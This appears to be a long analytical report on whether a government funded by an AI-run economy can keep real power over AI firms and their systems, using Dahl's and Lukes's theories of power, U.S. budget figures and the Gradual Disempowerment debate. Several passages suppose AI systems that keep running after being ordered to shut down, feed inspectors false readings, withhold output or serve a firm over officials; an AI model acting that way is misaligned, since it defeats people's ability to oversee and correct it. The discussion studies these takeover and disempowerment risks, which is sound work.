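# Can a state that lives off an AI-run economy keep power over the firms and systems that run it?

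## The question and the present position

In an AI-run economy, AI systems do nearly all the work that produces output, including most of the management. No country has such an economy yet. A government with one would get most of its revenue from the companies behind the AI systems and buy most of what it needs from them. Whether it could still tell those companies what to do is an open question.

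Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from four or five AI firms, meaning companies that develop or operate the AI systems on which production depends. Its army buys drones, ammunition and software from suppliers with hardly any employees, because AI does the design, the manufacturing and most of the management. The government then orders the AI firms to take one of their systems offline for six months while inspectors examine it. The firms think the order is foolish, and they would lose a great deal of money by complying. Would the system go offline?

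A state that lives off an AI-run economy can keep formal authority, the legal right to give an order, over the firms and systems that run it. The government has that authority here because parliament passed the statute, the minister signed the order and the courts upheld it. Real power is the ability to have an order carried out when those who receive it would rather refuse. The minister has reasons to hesitate before enforcing an order that would stop the system. Six months without it could reduce tax revenue, delay deliveries to the army and perhaps leave the pensions office unable to pay anyone, because its software runs on the same system. The firms' directors also have reasons to hesitate before refusing, since the government can fine them, seize their data centres and imprison them, as long as the people or machines that enforce its orders still carry them out.

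Dependence here means how much one side would lose, and for how long, if the other withdrew. The state and the AI firms depend on each other, so the state's reliance on the firms for revenue does not by itself determine whether it keeps power over them.

### Citizens, states, firms and machines

Writers on AI and power often treat three relationships as one. The first is between citizens and the state, which taxes and polices them and whose government they can vote out in a democracy. The second is between the state and AI firms. The third is between human beings, including officials and company owners, and the AI systems themselves. One side can lose power in any of these relationships without the other two changing.

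In an AI-run economy, citizens could lose their hold on the government, and the government could lose some of its independence from the firms. Either could happen without the other. If a president controlled every AI firm in the country and no longer needed the voters' work or taxes, citizens would lose power to the state, but the state would lose none and might be stronger than ever. Much of the worry about AI and democracy concerns this case, though it is often mixed with the other. *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* involves both losses. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any task a person can.) In it, Dorrell considers a government that takes a surplus from big technology companies and shares it among the population. He writes that such a government would not have to be undemocratic, but that its decisions would be more likely to follow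 a narrower group of corporate interests.

Suppose the AI firms refuse the minister's order and get away with it, while their machines keep doing what the owners want. The state has lost power, and a few people have gained it. Or suppose the owners tell the system to shut down, but it keeps running on other servers or gives the inspectors false readings. Then the minister and the owners have both lost power, regardless of the contracts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction, noting that the debate has focused on AI concentrating power in a small group of humans, and that a great deal of power could instead pass to AI systems at the expense of humans.

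An order therefore has to pass from the ministry to the firm, and then from people at the firm to its AI systems. It can fail at either step, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which. When a tax authority or a police force runs on AI, the step from people to AI also happens within the state itself.

Whether the minister's order is carried out depends on the state's power over AI firms and on people's power over AI systems. This report is about those two relationships. It does not cover whether citizens could keep their power over the state. That question matters at least as much for how anyone would want to live, since a state could control the firms and still ignore its citizens.

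### Where a government's money comes from, and where it goes

A government can tax, borrow, charge fees, sell things it owns or have its central bank create money. Rich countries rely mostly on taxes, and they collect much of that tax through people's jobs. In the United States, employers deduct income tax and payroll tax from each paycheck and send them to the federal government. Payroll tax, a levy on wages, funds Social Security, the public pension scheme, and part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Corporations pay a separate tax on their profits.

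The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) for July breaks down federal receipts by source for the first ten months of fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to July 2026). The table includes the Treasury's full-year figures for fiscal 2025 for comparison. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and shares are rounded.

| Source | Fiscal 2025 | Share | October 2025 to July 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
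| Individual income tax | 2,656 | 51% | 2,369 | 53% |
| Payroll tax and other social insurance | 1,748 | 33% | 1,523 | 34% |
| Corporate income tax | 452 | 9% | 293 | 7% |
| Customs duties | 195 | 4% | 154 | 3% |
| Everything else | 183 | 3% | 147 | 3% |
| Total | 5,235 | | 4,485 | |

Individual income tax and payroll tax together make up well over four fifths of federal receipts, but some of that is tax on investors' dividends and capital gains rather than on work. The amount that employers and other payers withhold is a closer measure of tax on work. It was $3,509 billion before refunds in fiscal 2025, or 67 percent of all receipts, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Budget summary with adjusted differences report September 2025* (2025). Subtracting all refunds to individuals, which surely overcorrects, leaves 61 percent.

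Dorrell gives nearly the same figure for 2024, just over 67 percent from taxes on employment, and 46 percent for the United Kingdom. The British government relies more on other taxes, including value added tax, but shoppers pay a sales tax largely out of their wages. Household spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, and consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, as Kulveit and colleagues point out. So a tax on spending also depends indirectly on people's jobs.

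A tax base made of paychecks has well over a hundred million payers, so no worker can pressure the government by quitting. Even a large employer, which sends in its workers' taxes, has limited leverage, because if it closes, most of its staff will eventually find work and pay tax elsewhere. If a handful of AI firms replace those workers as the tax base, the state loses this protection, whatever the tax rate.

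The mix also reflects choices that legislators made. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Dorrell cites, estimates that American taxes add about 25 percent to an employer's cost of labour and about 5 percent to the cost of capital such as software and equipment. Corporate tax raised $381 billion in fiscal 2026, about $70 billion less than the year before. UA.News' *US budget deficit reaches nearly $2 trillion in fiscal 2026*, a summary of CNBC's reporting, links the fall to the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2025. A government that depends on taxing paychecks today could pass a law to shift some of the tax burden onto companies, but it is harder to say how much that would raise once the paychecks had gone.

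Federal spending is also tied to people's work. Of the $6,284 billion the government spent in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, Social Security took 22 percent, Medicare 15 percent, other health programmes 13 percent and income security, which includes aid to poorer households, 10 percent. Much of this supports people who are too old, too ill or too poor to live on wages, and many pensioners earned their benefits through decades of work. The health spending pays for the work of doctors and nurses, among other things. Interest on the debt took another 15 percent.

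National defence accounted for 13 percent, or $804 billion, and the administration of justice for $90 billion. The money pays soldiers, federal agents, judges and prison staff, as well as contractors who employ engineers and welders. State and local police have their own budgets. Defence and justice are the parts of the federal government that would have to act if a company flatly refused an order. Together they cost $894 billion over the ten months, and corporate income tax raised about a third of that.

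At present, the American government could lose all its corporate tax revenue and still pay its soldiers and marshals, because it funds them largely from workers' taxes and loans. No group of companies can cut off that funding by withholding tax on its profits. In an AI-run economy, the government would lose that protection unless it had found a substitute.

Borrowing would help only for a while. The federal government took in $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026 and spent $7.40 trillion, according to *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. It borrowed to cover the gap. Lenders lend because they expect the government to keep collecting taxes. If they came to doubt that AI firms would keep paying, they would presumably charge higher interest or lend less during the dispute, when the government needed the money most.

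### How far the present economy is from an AI-run one

The United States is nowhere near an AI-run economy, judging by tax withholding, the measure that matters most to its treasury. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) estimates that payers withheld $2,228 billion in income and payroll taxes between October 2025 and April 2026, 3 percent more than in the same months a year earlier. That was again about two thirds of all federal receipts. If machines had begun to replace enough paid work to threaten the budget, withheld taxes should be one of the first places to see it, and there was no sign of it in those months.

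Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for work has stayed at around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, through electrification and the arrival of the computer. In an AI-run economy, that share would be close to zero, or at least a small fraction of what it is now.

The corporate tax figures also limit how much the treasury can depend on AI firms' profits today. Corporate taxes supplied about 7 percent of federal revenue in fiscal 2026, so the tax on AI firms' profits must have supplied less than that, and probably much less. This leaves out the income tax that AI firms' employees pay and the tax that investors pay on gains from the firms' shares. Even so, a share below 7 percent is far from most of the treasury's money.

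Paychecks are slow to reflect the shift to AI, though. A company can hand its pricing, purchasing and hiring decisions to an AI system while still paying the managers who approve them, and the tax authority would notice nothing. Control over decisions could therefore move to AI systems some time before tax revenue shifts away from wages. That would be the more important change for the relation between people and AI systems, but treasury accounts don't record it. Counting the firms that use AI, by contrast, can overstate the shift, since a firm can adopt a chatbot and keep all its staff.

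The question assumes near-complete automation, meaning that AI systems can do almost any job more cheaply than a person and employers use them instead. Some people might still work as artists, priests or politicians, but this would make little difference as long as their earnings were too small to fund a state. Near-complete automation is a strong assumption, and economists disagree about whether and when it will happen.

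In a model Dorrell describes, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh find that wages depend on the limits of human ability and the speed of automation. If there is a limit to how complex a task humans can perform, and automation reaches it, wages collapse. If there is no limit and automation proceeds slowly enough, there is always work for people and wages may rise forever. Wages can also collapse before full automation if machines take over tasks faster than investment in new productive assets can create demand for the displaced workers. A government that relies on taxing wages could then lose much of its revenue while people were still better than machines at many jobs.

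Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, doubts that society will hand over to AI everything it could. He argues that people may prefer a human teacher or psychologist and may feel a moral duty to keep humans involved in medicine and politics, although he accepts that these limits may shift as AI improves. Organised resistance could also slow automation. Striking American dockworkers failed to get a total ban on automating gates, cranes and lorries but won protection against fully automated equipment, and Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. Deals like these cover single industries and last only as long as the workers have some leverage to renew them, so they are better evidence that automation can be delayed than that it can be prevented.

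If automation stalled halfway, the problem would shrink but not vanish. A government that still drew a third of its revenue from paychecks would have a fallback if its relationship with the AI firms broke down, because it could pay its police and army through a long dispute. People who accept the assumption give two opposed answers for the harder case, in which that fallback is gone.

One view is that a government that cannot pay its bills or equip its army without the AI firms will in the end do what the firms want, or serve whatever goals their machines have, even if every law stays in force. The other view is that the state keeps power through force and law, because the firms' wealth consists of property that exists only as long as courts recognise it and police protect it, and a government that commands the police can take what it needs.

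## What it means for a state to hold real power

People who disagree about whether states will lose power to AI firms often agree that the law will still require the firms to obey, and that enforcing it could be very expensive for the government. They differ on whether a government in that position has real power, which is hard to settle while the firms have not refused anything.

Max Weber, a founder of sociology, defined power as the chance of realising one's will "even against the resistance of others" (translation quoted in Who Rules America's *Studying power*). Resistance matters because a firm might pay a tax it hardly notices even to a state that couldn't force it to pay.

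A government has real power over an AI firm if it has the formal authority to give the firm an order, can make the firm obey when it resists, and can survive a refusal for long enough to enforce the order.

Nobody notices that a state lacks endurance while firms comply. Suppose a minister orders an AI firm to take a system offline for six months. If the government could pay its police and pensioners for ten weeks without the AI firms' taxes and software, and needed four weeks to seize the data centres and get essential services running again, it could withstand a refusal. If it could pay them for only four weeks and needed ten, the money would run out six weeks before it could finish enforcing the order, even though the statute was still valid and the police were still willing. The firm's directors can make the same calculation. How far they could push their advantage depends on what they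 would lose themselves, which formal models of business leverage try to work out.

### Measuring power by the difference an order makes

In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. A policeman who makes drivers turn off a road they meant to follow has power over them, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would do so anyway.

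Dahl turned the idea into a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does something if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is then

M = p₁ − p₂

His example is a student with a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the teacher's threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in 100, the teacher's power over whether the student reads the book is 0.98. If a polite request doesn't change the chance, the teacher has no power by that method.

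Suppose the firm has a 2 percent chance of taking its system offline unprompted and a 90 percent chance if the minister orders it. Her power over that decision is the difference, 0.88. If ten years later the chance that the firm would obey the same order were only 30 percent, the figure would be 0.28, and the state would have lost most of its power over the decision without any change in the law. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get because nobody can observe the same firm both with and without the order.

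Dahl also separated power from its base, meaning the resources someone could use to influence others. The state's base includes statutes, courts and police, and the firms' base would include the large share of tax revenue they pay. He called the base inert because it changes nothing until someone uses it. Treasury figures can therefore show how much the state relies on AI firms, but not who would win a dispute.

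A state's power also varies from one matter to another. A government might collect all the tax an AI firm owes and still be unable to get one of the firm's systems switched off. Dahl saw no valid way to combine power over different matters into a single score. We may therefore be unable to say whether the state is more powerful than the firms, but we can usually say whether it could get a particular order carried out.

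### Orders that nobody gives

Suppose a minister considers an order that would take an AI system out of use for six months. Her officials warn her that this would hurt the economy, and she drops the idea before the firms hear of it. A list of the state's orders and the firms' responses would not include her decision.

Steven Lukes's *Power* (2005), first published in 1974, criticised his predecessors for looking only at open conflict. Two of them, Bachrach and Baratz, had already pointed out that power can keep an issue off the agenda, but Lukes argued that it can also shape what people want. *Lukes on power* (2010) quotes his claim that the most effective use of power is "to prevent such conflict from arising". Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 4 the 3rd dimension* (2013) records his suggestion that power is greatest when it controls what people think and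 want, so that they comply willingly. An AI firm would have this kind of power if its systems advised the ministry and, over the years, officials came to think it foolish to want inspections.

Textbooks often present this as a refutation of Dahl, but David Baldwin argues that the dispute had little or nothing to do with the abstract concept in his 1957 article. Baldwin seems right, because if a firm changes what officials want and they then act differently, the firm has got them to do something they would not otherwise have done. The definition can stay the same, but anyone applying it has to look at advice and drafts as well as orders.

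Charles Lindblom, a political economist, described how business can constrain a government without asking for anything. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his 1982 article, which argues that many market reforms automatically bring on punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. If a government doubled the minimum wage overnight, for instance, employers might hire fewer people without any of them intending to punish it. Lindblom had called this the privileged position of business in 1977, and Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, sees it in Tesla's dealings with the German state of Brandenburg, where the company opened a factory.

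Lindblom thought the dependence ran both ways. According to a review of his *Politics and Markets* in The New York Review of Books, he held that no market exists without the protection of political authority, and that every form of authority uses markets.

These accounts imply different ways for a state in an AI-run economy to lose power. By Dahl's measure, the state loses power when its orders have less effect on what the firms do. On Lukes's account, it also loses power when the firms' influence keeps officials from wanting an order they would otherwise have wanted. On Lindblom's, officials may know what they want but give it up because the economic damage would be too great. The minister who gave up the idea of a six-month shutdown fits Lindblom's account if the warning was true, and Lukes's if it was false and came from software the firm had supplied.

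### What disempowerment by AI can mean

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes two senses of power. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do things, roughly as in Dahl's definition. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things oneself. Bales also describes three ways AI could disempower people. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, for example because they cannot get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

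Bales writes about AI systems that seize power from humanity, but his two senses of power are also useful for thinking about governments and companies. An AI-run economy could pay for more hospitals and better weapons than any government has ever had. The state's power-to would grow, but its power over the firms that supplied the hospitals and weapons might shrink, and a minister who looked only at what the government could afford would not notice.

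One party can gain power-to without another losing it. Bales gives the example of a researcher who cures cancer and gets rich while everyone else gets healthier. He points out that a simple argument from "AI systems will gain power" to "humans will lose power" fails because it confuses power-to with power-over. The same mistake is easy to make about companies. A firm worth more than a small country's yearly output can do a great deal, but it may still be unable to defy a tax inspector. Bales accepts that power-to can help its owner gain power over others or take resources they need, so the worry remains, but it needs a further argument to support it.

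If the owners of four AI firms ran a country, humans would still be making the decisions, so it would not be disenfranchisement in this sense, no matter how little the government could do.

### Figurehead kings and agreeable governments

When the AI researcher Tom Davidson criticised the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors replied with the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. The king once had a lot of say over the customs duties collected in his name, and he could spend the money. Now he has hardly any say, and if he ordered the tax authority to send him the receipts, it would refuse.

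The British king has formal authority without real power, but the state lost no power when the monarchy did, because Parliament and ministers took it over. A state can therefore stay as strong as ever while the people at the top of it change or lose influence. An official can also gain while the state loses, as when a minister drops an inspection of an AI firm because she hopes for a job there.

The example is weaker as evidence that power slips away quietly. In the discussion below Davidson's notes, another commenter replies to the co-author that Charles I tried to rule against Parliament and was executed, and that James II lost his throne. Later kings gave up their remaining powers politely, with those precedents in mind.

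It is harder to tell whether a government has power over firms when it never wants anything they oppose. Dahl ran into a similar problem when he and two colleagues used voting records to rank 34 American senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. A senator who influenced nobody, but always guessed how the majority would vote and joined it, would rank at the top. Dahl called him a chameleon. Similarly, a government that only orders AI firms to do what they already plan to do would see every order followed, even if it had no power over them.

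A government that agrees with the firms has not necessarily lost power over them, because real power is an ability that a government can have without using. One government might share the firms' views and still be able to overrule them, while another might agree because it has learned not to make demands. Dahl suggested checking who proposed a policy first. He imagined a company president whose new policies always won instant compliance, until someone found that the head of the sales department had proposed every one of them. The same check would work on a ministry if its drafts and letters were dated. Twenty years without a disagreement would be suspicious in any case, because the firms would presumably want to pay less tax than the treasury wanted to collect.

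### A data centre that the courts protect

Suppose most voters want a company to switch off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model, but the company has broken no law. In a liberal democracy the majority cannot quickly force the company to do this, because the company can go to court and the judge will protect it. Some people conclude that the public had already lost control of companies before AI.

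The state in this case is constrained but not disempowered. The judge who is stopping the ministry is part of the state and applies laws that the legislature can change. If enough legislators cared, they could defeat the company by passing a new statute, compensating the owner where the constitution required it, and sending officers to cut off the electricity. Voters may find it very hard to make legislators care, but that is a matter of citizens' power over the state.

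A state is disempowered when it has lost every effective way to get its orders carried out against a firm's wishes, and the loss lasts. If it still has a way, even a slow and expensive one, it is only constrained. But a slow method can become useless if the firm can act faster. For example, if a new statute takes eighteen months and the company can copy its model to servers abroad over a weekend, the state still has power over the company's building but not over the model.

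The economic punishments that Lindblom described also constrain governments in ordinary times. According to Farrelly's summary, they repress change without completely stopping it. Governments do pass laws that businesses dislike. Disempowerment would begin if the punishment for almost any important order became, and remained, more than the government could bear.

### Handing decisions to an AI that does what the government wants

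Suppose a government delegates nearly every decision to an aligned AI system, one that reliably does what the government intends. The system sets tax rates, inspects the AI firms and drafts the laws. Ministers sign what it gives them, and they would have made the same choices themselves with enough time and knowledge.

Davidson sees no loss in handing decisions to aligned AI. People are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, he writes, and an aligned AI could be much better in all these ways. He cares whether decisions are good for people, or are the ones they would have wanted, and he thinks handing over could increase their effective control. Keeping humans in charge might then be like letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. This argument is part of a wider critique of the idea that people would gradually lose power, but it is persuasive on its own. A minister who delegates to ten thousand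 competent civil servants can do more than one who insists on deciding every case, and delegating in this way isn't usually seen as losing power.

But she can take the work back from her civil servants. On the contrary view, people no longer hold a power that none of them could take back, however well the system uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Bales cites, holds that the ability to control someone is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. A servant whose kind master never interferes is still under the master's power. Robert Sparrow's *Friendly AI Will Still be our Master* applies the idea to AI. Bales takes no side on whether Pettit and Sparrow are right. He does think AI systems with control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate people in this sense, but unlike Davidson, he assumes the systems have no concern for human flourishing.

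The co-author who replied to Davidson asks whom the government's AI is aligned with. If it serves the state in general, officials merely approve its decisions and no human has real power. If it serves particular people, such as the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship. Davidson asks in response why officials would not foresee this and adjust the system's goals. They might, but only if they were still able to, which is the point in dispute.

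Suppose the ministers order the system to hand the pensions office back to human staff. An aligned system would obey. But if the last person who knew how to run the office retired fifteen years ago, payments would stop on the day of the handover, and the ministers would soon ask the system to take over again. The government had authority and obedience but lacked endurance, because it could not keep the office running without the system.

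A government that delegates work to an aligned AI therefore keeps real power as long as it could take the work back. To do that, it needs a system that would comply and a fallback, either people or other machines, that could do the work. If it lacks either, it has lost real power, even if every decision the system makes is excellent. Delegating might still be worthwhile. An aligned system would probably warn ministers to keep a fallback, and they might decide that it wasn't worth the money.

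A state can also keep its power over AI firms while the people in its government lose theirs to an AI system. For example, an AI-run tax authority might go on collecting everything the firms owe after ministers have lost any say in the rates.

### Signs to look for

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways AI firms and states weaken or strengthen each other. A firm can refuse to share data, keep the details of its models secret or threaten to move to a country with weaker rules. A state can impose fines, require audits or cut a firm off from the electricity grid. This list shows what each side could try, but to judge who has real power, we also need to know what happened when they tried it.

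The best sign that a state holds real power over AI firms is a law that they fought unsuccessfully and then obeyed, even though obeying it significantly hurt their business. Their opposition suggests that p₂ in Dahl's formula, the chance that they would have done the same thing without the law, was low. An observer should check that the firms changed what they did, because a firm that pays the same fine every year and carries on as before is in effect paying for permission to break the law. It also helps to know how often a threat to relocate was enough to get a bill weakened. A fall in the number of disputes is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the firms have accepted the government's authority or that the government has stopped making demands of them.

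Endurance is hard to observe in ordinary times, so a government would have to test it. It could work out how many weeks it could pay its police without the AI firms' taxes. It could switch off a supplier's system in one pensions office for a week and see whether the payments still went out. Where AI makes the decisions, it could count how often officials overruled the system and whether their decisions stood. A count of zero might mean that the system was very good or that nobody was checking, and the government could find out which by having officials do one of the system's jobs themselves for a month each year.

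## The argument that dependence leads to disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* makes one of the fullest cases that people could lose power to AI without a revolt or a coup. In its chapter on states, Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about citizens losing control of their governments, and they expect AI to make some of those governments stronger. Their argument would need several more premises to show that a government would lose power to the AI firms that fund and supply it.

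### What the chapter on states claims

The chapter starts from the idea that states serve people's interests largely because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this reliance helped make states more inclusive. A government that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces.

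If AI systems come to do much of the work and the inventing, they will also generate much of the tax revenue. The government would then have less reason to invest in people's skills and would rely more on AI systems and their profits. On this argument, countries might begin to lose one of the main drivers of civic participation and democracy, as in rentier states.

According to this argument, the people who serve in the police, intelligence services and army restrain the government in two ways. A government can't antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the people they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while someone else did. They can also refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organisations. Automated forces would weaken both restraints. They could also watch the population more closely and break up unrest before it put any pressure on the government.

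The argument also applies to the legal system, where AI systems already draft contracts and analyse legal documents. In future, they might draft legislation, interpret it and decide cases. People would then have less say in the law, and it might become too complex for them to deal with without an AI system's help.

In the arguments about tax and security, citizens lose power but the government doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues write that automating the security apparatus could "confer more power to the government". They also expect governments to adopt AI partly to gain more control, since AI systems that a government successfully controls don't take bribes or build power bases of their own.

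The argument about law is less clear-cut, because ministers can find a statute as hard to understand as anyone else does. The prediction is that politicians will ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is, until citizens and politicians have little to do with the important decisions. Officials would then have lost power to AI systems, but the state would not necessarily have lost any to AI firms.

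The paper comes closest to that second kind of loss in a later chapter, on how the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Kulveit and colleagues write that companies have often lobbied governments to act against the public interest, and they cite the tobacco industry's campaign over several decades. They expect firms that replace workers with AI to use their growing wealth in the same way. But many governments eventually taxed tobacco heavily and banned smoking in public places over the industry's objections. The companies gained valuable years of delay without taking away the state's ability to act.

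Even the link between taxes and democracy may matter less than the chapter suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of the paper but doubts that this link is crucial. He recalls that Mitt Romney, the Republican presidential candidate in 2012, wrote off the 47 percent of Americans who he said paid no income tax. They could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks any influence ordinary people have comes from what they could do if the system failed them, such as strike, rebel or not be there to do the work. By the same reasoning, how much of the government's money comes from AI firms matters less than what they could do if they and the government fell out.

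### The longer argument

An argument that takes the state from dependence to disempowerment could run as follows.

1. AI systems produce nearly all of the country's output.
2. The state therefore gets most of its revenue and supplies from AI firms and their systems.
3. Whoever can withhold that revenue and those supplies has leverage over the state.
4. The state can't break this leverage by force, because its weapons, surveillance and police software come from the same source.
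5. The state can't escape by using less AI or by slowing the firms down, because rival states that do neither will overtake it.
6. So the state loses real power over AI firms and systems, even if it keeps its formal authority.

Most of these premises are empirical and could turn out true or false. Nobody knows yet whether AI will do nearly all the work. If it does, legislators will still have some choice about what to tax. A government could build its own weapons factories and train its own AI models. Then it would not rely on the firms it wanted to coerce for the means to coerce them. Whether rivals would overtake a cautious state depends on how much its caution slows it down.

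The premise about leverage is partly true by definition, since leverage means being able to hurt people by withholding something they need. But it also assumes that somebody can withhold it, and this is the weakest step in the argument. A country could get all its electricity from dams without the dams having any leverage over it. Dependence on AI would endanger the state only if the people who run the AI firms, or the AI systems themselves, could cut it off.

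The directors of a single firm usually couldn't do that alone. If one of five AI firms stopped paying tax and supplying the government, the other four could go on doing both and would gladly take its customers. In a response to the paper, quoted by Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen points out that a whole society acting together could take almost anything from one person, yet this hardly ever happens. He expects little collusion between AI systems in China and AI systems in America. Mowshowitz answers that people can lose power gradually without any collusion, and that the paper doesn't claim there will be any. He is right about the paper, because ordinary competition could push people aside without anyone planning it. But an argument that relies on firms withholding tax and supplies works only if several firms act together, or if the state can't manage without one of them.

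AI systems could withhold output themselves if they were misaligned, or if their owners had stopped supervising them. Mowshowitz thinks many owners will stop. He argues that an AI system gets more done when it can act without asking permission, so people who insist on control will lose out to people who don't. If he is right and AI systems did withhold output, the people the state could fine or arrest might be unable to restore it.

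The fourth premise has a gap too, because a company that makes a drone doesn't necessarily command it. The state's position would be much worse if the company could disable the drone remotely.

### Would power go to a few people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson mainly objects that the paper doesn't show how everyone could lose power. He accepts that a state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. Power could then pass to a fairly small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But if AI systems do what these people want, he can't see why they would lose power too.

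Davidson asks for a concrete account of how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power. He argues that these leaders would want truthful AI systems and could get them, and that the systems would warn them if they were going to lose power. Only a few dozen leaders would be involved, so they could probably reach an agreement, with AI to help them. Davidson concedes that everyone might lose power even with aligned AI, but he guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

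He is also unconvinced that people would become poor relative to machines. Human work might be worthless, but some people would own shares and other assets, and AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages of their own, people could tax those wages at more than 50 percent. One of the paper's co-authors replies that both kinds of income depend on the state, which has to enforce property rights and collect the tax. The less people earn by working, the more they need the state to be able to do both.

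Davidson's objection is a good one against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it is a weaker reason to think that a government would keep its power. He puts presidents and chief executives in the same small group and argues that the group would keep its power, but he doesn't say which of them would win a conflict between them. If the owners of the AI firms won, power would go to a few people, much as Davidson predicts, but the state would lose it. He lists governments' ability to regulate companies among the reasons to expect coordination to work, but whether governments would keep that ability is the question in dispute.

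Davidson also tries to build the best version of the paper's argument, and he finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, with separate systems in the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting the models for customers. The systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Anyone who uses them freely gets ahead, and people come to believe things that excuse what they are doing, such as that an AI system may as well spend resources on its own projects. Those who want truthful AI and careful use become a shrinking minority.

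This version of the argument depends on far too many people being involved to reach a private agreement. A few dozen leaders might manage to restrain themselves, but hundreds of firms and their customers probably wouldn't. A government might still prefer to face hundreds of firms, since they would find it harder to join forces against it. It could also impose by law the restraint they couldn't agree on.

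David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, is closer to Davidson's view than the dispute suggests. In August 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he thinks the most likely future is one where gradual disempowerment gets partway before either alignment fails or a much faster AI takeover happens. He thinks people could lose power even if all AI systems do as their owners tell them, but he doesn't expect the gradual process to run to completion.

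### Would leaders let it happen?

Duvenaud credits the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address. The objection is that an AI system really aligned with one person or organisation would eventually work on this problem on their behalf.

A longer version of the objection appears in the paper's comment thread. Before putting AI in charge of an organisation, its leaders would ask an AI system what would happen to them. If it told them they would lose all control, they would do something else. Ordinary selfishness would be enough to motivate them, without public spirit or an agreement with anyone. Shareholders and board members would vote to keep their power. If the AI systems running a few organisations began acting on their own, the courts could deal with them, and at worst the systems would take some of the world's resources. The commenter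 worries about people who seize power by deceiving everyone else, but doesn't believe that very powerful people would wait to ask for advice until their own organisations had already fooled them.

A minister about to hand the tax authority over to an AI system could ask an AI adviser whether she would be able to take it back. If the same firm had supplied both the adviser and the tax system, she would need some way of knowing that the adviser was aligned with her and not with the firm before she could rely on its answer.

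The co-author who answered Davidson thinks this objection overestimates how free leaders are. He argues that the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than they control it. A reply in the comment thread describes an exchange in which the leader receives status, money and some power, and in return does what keeps the institution going. Most of this happens without the leader noticing.

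If that is right, AI systems in a ministry would serve the ministry rather than the minister. That would weaken ministers but not necessarily the state, since an AI system that ran the tax authority could still collect everything the AI firms owed.

The state could still lose out if outsiders decided what the system was for. Duvenaud imagines a government that starts using an AI system slightly more capable than any human. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first, others want them to put the country first, and the instructions end up as a muddle of both. Factions then compete to rewrite them, until the system mostly promotes the growth of one power structure. An AI firm with enough friends in the government could be one of those factions, in which case the state could lose out without anyone withholding anything from it.

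Another answer is that leaders who insist on deciding things themselves will be too slow. A commenter who defends the paper argues that AI will be able to simulate a meeting in seconds, so an organisation that spends hours or weeks letting humans reach an informed decision would not survive. Leaders who care mostly about surviving the next few years would replace those who worry about keeping control in the long run. Elsewhere, a co-author says that some leaders might knowingly accept a deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over.

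According to the longer objection, humans will hand over most decisions, but this is harmless as long as humans decide who gets to spend the profits. An investor can own a company for decades without attending a meeting, provided she can replace the managers. Similarly, a government could leave daily decisions to fast machines if it could still stop or replace them. The argument from speed is most convincing where stopping the machines for even a few days would be disastrous, as it might be for an army during a war.

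Wealth and political connections may not be enough to protect an elite when the economy changes. Duvenaud told Wiblin that before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening. They still mostly missed out on the new wealth. This is decent evidence that elites don't always notice a change in time and secure a share of the gains. It is weaker evidence about states, because the British government taxed the new industries and became far more powerful than when land was the main source of wealth.

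### What rivalry adds

The fifth premise is meant to show that a government that saw the danger could not avoid it by keeping human staff in its ministries and slowing down the AI firms. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that rely on humans for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind countries that give more power to AI systems. They expect the advantage of moving first to be especially large in weapons, economic planning and diplomacy.

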